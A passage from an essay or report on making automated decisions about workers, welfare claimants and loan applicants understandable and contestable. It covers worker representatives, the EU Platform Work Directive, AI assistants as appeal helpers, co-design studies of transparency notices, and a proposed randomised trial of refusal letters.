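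A works council can compare what the company told it with what individual employees received, and it is more likely than they are to know what to ask next. But neither the council's right to information nor the employees' own right necessarily covers results. A delivery company could accurately explain how it allocates jobs without revealing that older couriers get fewer of them.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, entitles platform workers' representatives to similar information. They can also bring in an expert to help with problems like the 40 unreadable files, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. In 2023, James Farrar of the ADCU predicted that the proposed directive would be "a pointless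 paper tiger" unless governments enforced it, and the drivers' experience with court orders suggests that his concern was reasonable.

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* proposes that when a company acts on a worker's risk score, it should say what share of workers in the area fall into the same category. If it suspends a driver for faking his location, it should say whether others nearby had technical problems with the app. The driver could not find this out from his own data, yet it might be his best defence. The organisation also wants unions and researchers to be able to test a copy of the system, for example by simulating passengers and drivers to see who gets which job. Access to the three latest versions would let them check what an update had changed.

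Employees and platform workers are easier to represent than most affected people because they have a continuing relationship with the same company. Rejected job applicants and tenants rarely know who else was rejected, and no works council represents them.

### Mapping a welfare system from its register

Welfare claimants can sometimes rely on ombudsmen and advocacy groups. In their study of a Dutch city's register, de Troya and colleagues also examined how the city's welfare software, Avola, might fail people. They mapped the organisations, documents and procedures in the register entry and asked workshop participants to add what was missing.

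The advocates added ways to complain outside the city administration, such as the data protection authority and the courts. City staff added the politicians who approve the software. The ombudsman's staff added counsellors and youth organisations that could help claimants. They also pointed out that the meeting between claimant and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

The researchers combined the maps and analysed them with a method from safety engineering that looks for ways several safeguards could fail in succession. In one scenario, a claimant's record is out of date, Avola recommends refusing the benefit, and the caseworker trusts the recommendation. The claimant complains, and the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. Because the city does not track errors, it may never notice that other claimants have had the same problem, and the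 developer does not fix it.

This failure is possible, but nobody had observed it. An ombudsman could still use the scenario to ask the city who reviews complaints and whether anyone counts them by cause. The register alone would not have prompted either question, since much of the scenario came from interviews and an unpublished assessment.

### AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are much easier to reach than a union or an ombudsman. Someone can paste in a refusal letter and get an explanation and a draft appeal within minutes, in their own language. This could help most at the start, since more than half of those in the Dutch survey who did not complain about an unexplained decision did not know that they could, or where or how. An assistant can usually answer such general questions and can draft a request for personal data that the person might never have written alone.

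An AI assistant knows much less about the particular decision. If the loan applicant's letter gives her level of debt as a reason, an assistant can explain the phrase and suggest that she ask for the figure on file. It cannot tell her that the lender has recorded €12,000 when she owes €1,000. If she asks why she was refused, it may offer plausible reasons that have nothing to do with the lender's model. Unlike a general assistant, the chatbot that reduced people's mistakes about credit limits had access to the model's figures and a list of what each explanation could not show.

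Assistants that write code could also do much of the tedious work on files like Uber's. But an assistant with only one driver's files might well have trusted the "original fare" label in the year when the column meant something else.

AI assistants can also invent legal authorities. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases in which someone had relied on material made up by AI, many of them involving people without a lawyer. Newer models probably do this less often, but a person without legal training will struggle to spot it. An appeal against a refused loan seldom needs case law, so the applicant would be safer sending a short letter with her bank statement.

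It is not clear whether AI-written appeals succeed more often than others. Counterforce Health and Claimable, two American services that use AI to draft health insurance appeals, have reported success rates of 70% or more, while insurers on the public marketplaces reverse about 43% of the denials that people appeal. The comparison is weak because people who seek out such a service may have stronger cases, and a company can choose which kinds of denial it handles. A better test would offer the tool to a random half of a group of people with denied claims and compare the share of each half who got their denial reversed, counting people who never appealed in the totals.

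More appeals also mean more work for reviewers. PPC Land reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, warned in July 2026 that complaint volumes driven partly by AI were straining those authorities.

If AI assistants increase the number of appeals, more applicants could get wrong decisions corrected, but each justified appeal could be less likely to succeed. Suppose a lender's reviewers receive 100 appeals a month, 40 of them justified, and have enough time to recognise 90% of the justified ones. They reverse 36 decisions. AI assistants then raise the number of appeals to 300, 90 of them justified, and the reviewers, with a third of the time for each, recognise only half of the justified ones. They reverse 45 decisions, but a justified appeal's chance of success falls from 90% to 50%. The lender could hire more reviewers. It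 could also have software read the appeals, but applicants might then get a second automated decision instead of the human review they asked for.

Assistants also do little to reveal patterns across cases. A thousand refused applicants could each get help from the same chatbot without learning about the others. A union or non-profit that offered its own assistant could ask users for permission to pool their letters and data, as WIE does with drivers' files, and then look for patterns in the refusals.

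## Designing the information with the people who will receive it

Unions, ombudsmen and AI assistants mostly have to work with information that others have already written. Before writing it, organisations could ask the people who will receive it what they need to know. Researchers have tried this with job seekers, retired people, social media users and teenagers, using four main methods, often in combination.

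| Method | What participants do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-driven interview | Ask a researcher whatever they want to know about a system | Questions that experts did not think of | Anything people don't know to ask about |
| Deliberative workshop | Learn about a subject over several sessions and make recommendations | Considered views, and how they change | The reaction of someone who has had no preparation |
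| Prototype testing | Look at or try out a mock-up | Confusing wording and layout | Whether the real thing would help after a real decision |
| Co-design | Help draft the information or its format | What people give up when space is short | Whether the organisation will use the result |

### Questions from job seekers and retired people

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half of them considered a system that predicts how likely Austrian job seekers are to find work. It used a simple statistical model to turn a person's age, education, nationality and other details into two scores, which counsellors would consult when choosing what support to offer. A private company developed the system for the public employment service, which put it on hold in 2021, before it went live, because of privacy objections.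 The other half considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Each group included people the system would monitor or score and people who would use it at work, such as job counsellors and care workers.

Participants imagined they were voting on whether to adopt the system. For 15 minutes they asked whatever they liked, and a researcher answered from prepared material. For another 15 minutes they could also consult a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. The final vote was 11 to one for the wristband and six to five against the employment system, with one abstention.

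Nine people became more confident in their decision, but only four felt they understood the system better, and six felt they understood it less. A lower rating can be a sign of progress, as it was for the job seeker who explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Some high ratings were poorly founded, and one retired participant based theirs on late-night television programmes about AI. The interviews did not include a test, so it is hard to know whose self-assessment was right.

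Several people sensed that they were missing something but couldn't say what. Others wanted to rely on somebody else's judgment, like the participant who asked, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Some saw no point in understanding the system because they expected the job agency's interests to come first anyway. Letting people ask questions therefore helps those who already have some idea of what to ask. Schmude and colleagues suggest explaining systems to groups, who can pool what they know, and working with the organisations that people already turn to for advice about money or the law.

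### What a list of model facts leaves out

Participants asked 388 questions: 187 about the system's technical details, 43 about its data, 89 about how people would use it, and 69 about its background, such as who had developed it and why. They asked many of the technical questions only after seeing the experts' list, so without the list, questions about use and background would probably have made up more than 41% of the total.

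Schmude and colleagues sorted the questions into a new question bank for people without technical training. It keeps much of the experts' list, but all its entries on use and background are new. The table contrasts what a developer might publish about the employment system with what participants wanted to know.

| Subject | A typical model fact | What participants asked |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None | Why does the agency want this, and what does society gain? |
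| Data | The source and number of records | Are the data correct, representative and safe? |
| Result | A short-term and a long-term score | Can job seeker and counsellor still talk things over? |
| Mistakes | The error rate | How can someone correct a result or appeal? |

A fact about a model can also be accurate but leave out what matters. One counsellor asked what the input "regional labour market" meant. The researcher explained that it showed how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor called this "quite discriminatory" and voted against the system. Someone who read only the input's name could easily have missed the problem.

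According to Schmude and colleagues, people who saw high risks in a system asked about the intentions behind it, while people who saw low risks asked how it worked in practice. Most questions about intentions came from the employment group, and 30 of the 31 questions about operating the system came from the wristband group, who wanted to know, for example, whether they could shower with it. But risk may not explain this difference. People have to charge and wear a wristband, whereas job seekers do not operate their own employability score. Participants in the employment group were also wary of the job agency, which may have prompted their questions about intentions. A better test would be to give all participants the same system but describe it as riskier to some than to others.

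Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt (2024), in *Explainability as a Means for Transparency*, found a similar pattern in focus groups where 26 people discussed three invented apps, one each for investment advice, mushroom identification and choosing music. Participants wanted to know who had made the investment and mushroom apps, where a mistake could be harmful, but did not ask this about the music app. When the mushroom app displayed "I don't recommend it", one participant wondered whether "I" was a mushroom society or a neighbour who had scanned an encyclopaedia.

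The participants hoped that a well-known name would tell them whether to trust an app, while Mary Louis needed names to know whom to challenge. Names are easy to supply, but intentions are harder because organisations often decide in private why to buy a system, and an organisation that describes its own motives will probably choose the most flattering ones.

### A short notice with the detail behind it

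BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports deliberative research for the British government. The firm recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and digital skills, and 32 completed the research. Over several weeks, they did online tasks and met on Zoom in groups of six. They discussed three systems, and their average trust out of 10 was 3.9 for software that scores video job interviews, 4.7 for software that helps police decide where to send officers, and 7.5 for a car park camera that reads number plates.

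Participants thought that all the information should be available somewhere, but few expected to read it unless something went wrong, so they designed two tiers. Tier one was a brief notice, sent or shown to the people affected, covering what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it and where to ask questions. Tier two contained everything else, for anyone who looked for it. For the job interviews, they wanted a notice in the application form, details on the employer's website, and an email with the result and an explanation of how the software had assessed the application.

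Participants ranked contact details sixth out of nine kinds of information when working individually, but contact details became one of the most important items when they drafted notices in groups. "I need to know who to contact if it goes wrong," one participant said. People can probably judge the value of contact details better when they imagine needing them.

Information about risks came third in the individual rankings, but some participants later worried that it would alarm people, and most were content to leave it in tier two. Leaving it there could make a notice more reassuring without making it more useful. BritainThinks had to find out what would increase both understanding and trust, and those aims can conflict. A job seeker who learned that the software often misheard regional accents would trust it less, but would have a reason to ask for a human interviewer.

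The UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) credits this research with the idea of two tiers. Officials also wrote that they had implemented the recommendation, according to Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom*. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* still has both tiers, but they are now parts of a record that public bodies publish online, so people have to look up even the short version. Participants had wanted the short version at the car park entrance or in the application form. Public bodies can still send notices of their own.

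Participants also compared two existing ways of publishing the details. They liked Helsinki's register, which has short summaries with a "read more" option, and thought a long document from New York was meant for academics. They only gave opinions, so it isn't known whether they could have found a particular fact faster in Helsinki's register.

### Mock-ups for social media users

*This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022) describes two rounds of research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. In the first, 30 social media users sorted cards with possible topics by importance, sketched a report on how a platform recommends content, and criticised extracts from real privacy policies. They wanted to know what data platforms collect and infer about them, where the data go, and what they can change. Most did not want to read about the algorithm's goals, because they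 assumed the goal was to make money.

The job seekers in Austria were much more interested in the score's purpose, perhaps because it was less obvious. An employment service might use a score to help people, to save money or to decide whom to stop helping.

Luria and a design team turned the participants' ideas into four mock-ups for an imaginary platform. Sixteen of the participants came back to discuss them.

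| Mock-up | What it showed | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Your Quantified Self | Charts of the user's data and activity | Easy to take in, but some saw no use for a count of their own posts |
| Inferences | What the platform had guessed about the user, and from which data | Useful, though some disliked that the platform collected this |
| How the Recommendation Algorithm Works | Settings that changed the user's data and showed the effect on the feed | They tended to skip the written explanation and liked the settings, though some would use them only once |
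| Data Movement On and Off the Platform | Data coming from and going to other companies, with ways to stop some of it | Popular for the control it offered, though some wanted a single button |

After seeing the first mock-up, which showed invented data for a fictional platform, one participant said they would feel safer on that platform than on any that did not publish such a report. A lender could win the same confidence with an attractive page that left out an input it did not want to discuss, so a good reaction to a design is no evidence that its content is complete or true.

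*A call to action*, by Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, reports similar priorities among teenagers. The researchers held 25 two-hour "youth juries" in the English Midlands with 260 young people, most aged 13 to 17. Participants looked at a flowchart, some computer code and a formula that Facebook had used to explain its news feed. Few found the code or formula helpful, and one suspected that the flowchart was an attempt to reveal as little as possible. "Don't release the code, release what the code does," another advised. Participants wanted to know why an algorithm did something and which of their data it used, and they wanted more control over those data. Some suggested offering a choice of formats, such as a video or bullet points.

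Volunteers from the first 14 juries then helped design the activities for the other 11, including a set of cards showing the types of data that platforms collect. The volunteers could influence the research this way, but not the platforms.

### Who decides what the public gets to see

Organisations can also limit what people discuss by choosing which systems to show them. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea, 2023) describes this problem in the Living With Data project. The researchers prepared diagrams and descriptions of British public systems to discuss with members of the public. They asked the BBC and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits, for systems that processed people's data with algorithms and might affect some groups differently from others.

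The two organisations made the final choice of systems, and most of those they offered were small and still in development. The department's only algorithmic processing was a feature it might add later to check claimants' identities. For a national store of health data created during the Covid-19 pandemic, the researchers had to rely on public documents, which were incomplete and kept changing. According to the official website in April 2020, the data would be used only for Covid-19, but by June the website allowed for other uses.

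Bates and colleagues make seven proposals in response. Organisations should have to list the systems they use or are developing, so that outsiders can choose which ones to examine. Outsiders should also have a say in what organisations disclose. Descriptions of a system should cover its possible effects on society, contain neither too much nor too little detail, and show what is uncertain, as the researchers did by blurring the parts of their own diagrams they were unsure about. Disclosure can begin while a system is still being designed, and somebody has to pay for the work. They call this socially meaningful transparency because it is meant to let the public debate such systems, as well as help individuals use them.

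Most of the people in these design studies could change only how a system was described. Randeep, a participant in the BritainThinks research, rated his trust in software that scores job interviews at two out of 10 at the start and one out of 10 at the end. He could help write a better notice for applicants, but his task did not include deciding whether employers should use the software.

This leads to the criticism that participation can legitimise decisions an organisation has already made. Bates and colleagues report a similar criticism of transparency, that companies can use it for public relations and that people who demand transparency about a system instead of a ban may seem to accept its use, even in criminal sentencing. The argument applies at least as well to participation. A benefits office that has already bought its software could invite claimants to improve the leaflet, then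 announce that claimants had helped to design the system. Claimants who oppose any use of the software would have to choose between staying away and appearing to approve of it.

Bates and colleagues accept much of the criticism of transparency but reply that people need to understand these systems before they can debate them or make democratic decisions about them. They also mention an American environmental law that gives the public a say before a project begins. The Austrian interviews support part of their reply, since the counsellor voted against the system after learning that it took account of where people lived. A more practical reply is that a person refused today needs a letter she can understand, whether or not the system should exist.

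I think we can accept both the criticism and the practical reply for a letter, but neither justifies calling a rewritten leaflet public consent.

To guard against this misuse, an organisation could state beforehand what participants can change, including whether they can reject the system. Afterwards, it could publish the recommendations it turned down and explain why.

### What people ask for and what works for them

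People who join design studies often differ from those who most need a clear explanation. Luria recruited through an online research platform, so the participants were frequent computer users. Schmude and colleagues took more trouble to find people without technical knowledge, but none of the many care institutions they contacted would work with them. The Dutch data protection authority planned to consult the audience of a privacy conference on its draft guidelines and have them design their own explanations, according to its May 2026 workshop announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. Such an audience is good at spotting legal gaps, but probably includes few people who have recently struggled to understand a refusal.

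The Austrian participants also had nothing real at stake. They asked what they would need to know before adopting a system, but a person who has just been refused has more urgent questions, such as what the organisation has on file, who can change the decision and by when. It would be better to recruit people who have been refused. Researchers would have to pay them properly, since they may be short of time and money, and be ready to refer them to someone who can help with their case.

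People sometimes prefer formats that don't help them. Luria's participants were enthusiastic about charts, but Schmude and colleagues cite a study in which people without technical training preferred visual explanations to text and then had difficulty interpreting them. People also predict their own behaviour poorly. Werz and colleagues point out that many internet users say they care about privacy but do little to protect it. BritainThinks profiles three participants who were likely, by the end of the research, to look up more about the algorithm they had discussed, but they had been paid to spend weeks on the subject.

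Researchers can ask people what information they need, then test drafts by giving readers a task. For the refused loan applicant, they could write two versions of her letter that both include the wrong debt, one with a chart of points and one with a plain list of the data on file, and count how many readers find the mistake. The comprehension experiments ran similar tests on explanations that researchers had written themselves.

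Writing one text for everyone is also difficult. In the Austrian interviews, questions about how the developers had built the system came mainly from counsellors, while one job seeker wanted to know about a right of appeal. Layering the information helps, but the top layer has room for only a few items, and whoever chooses them decides what most people will learn.

Technical standards don't yet solve this problem. IEEE 7001, a standard from an engineering association, grades a system's transparency to its users from 0 to 5. The top level requires a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation. For *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) surveyed and interviewed designers about a draft of the standard, and many did not find its recommendations particularly appropriate. The researchers want standards bodies, designers and users to work together more closely.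 A refused applicant might well gain more from an address and a deadline than from a continuous explanation.

### A trial with real refusals

None of these design studies measured whether the information helped anyone to overturn a decision. A bank or benefits office could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive one of three notices: the standard one, one designed with people who had been refused before, or one written by professional writers who had not consulted any applicants. The third notice is needed to tell whether any advantage of the co-designed notice came from the participants' ideas or from its being shorter and clearer.

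| Outcome | How to measure it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | Independent staff check a random sample of files from each group, then see which errors applicants got corrected | Complaints alone would not reveal the errors that nobody noticed |
| Appeals made | As a share of everyone refused | The notice may affect who appeals |
| Appeals won | Also as a share of everyone refused | More appeals can mean a lower success rate but more corrected decisions |
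| Later approvals | Approvals within two years, and whether the borrowers repay | A loan that ends in default is a poor result for the applicant too |

The people who review appeals should not know which notice an applicant received. The organisation would also need enough reviewers, since a large number of appeals from one group would leave them less time for the others. It should correct any remaining errors in the sampled files after the appeal deadline.

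Such a trial would have to be much larger than the design studies. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with a given outcome under the two notices. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 refused applicants appeal and four of those 10 win, roughly as with American health insurance. Detecting a doubling of appeals would take about 2,300 people per group, and detecting a doubling of successful appeals would take about 5,800. With three groups, the larger figure means some 17,500 refusals in total. A large bank could manage this, but a small town's benefits office would have to join with other offices.

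The experiment with credit-score emails to Sallie Mae's customers used a similar method. But those borrowers had not recently been refused anything, applicants had not designed the emails, and the researchers did not measure corrections or appeals.

A lender has little commercial reason to run a trial that might lead to more successful appeals against it, so a public agency or regulator is a more likely sponsor. The sponsor should choose an organisation that hears appeals. If the notices didn't change the number of appeals won, the reviewers could still be at fault. The trial could check this by also giving reviewers more time on a random half of the appeals. If the extra time led to more reversals, better notices alone would not be enough.
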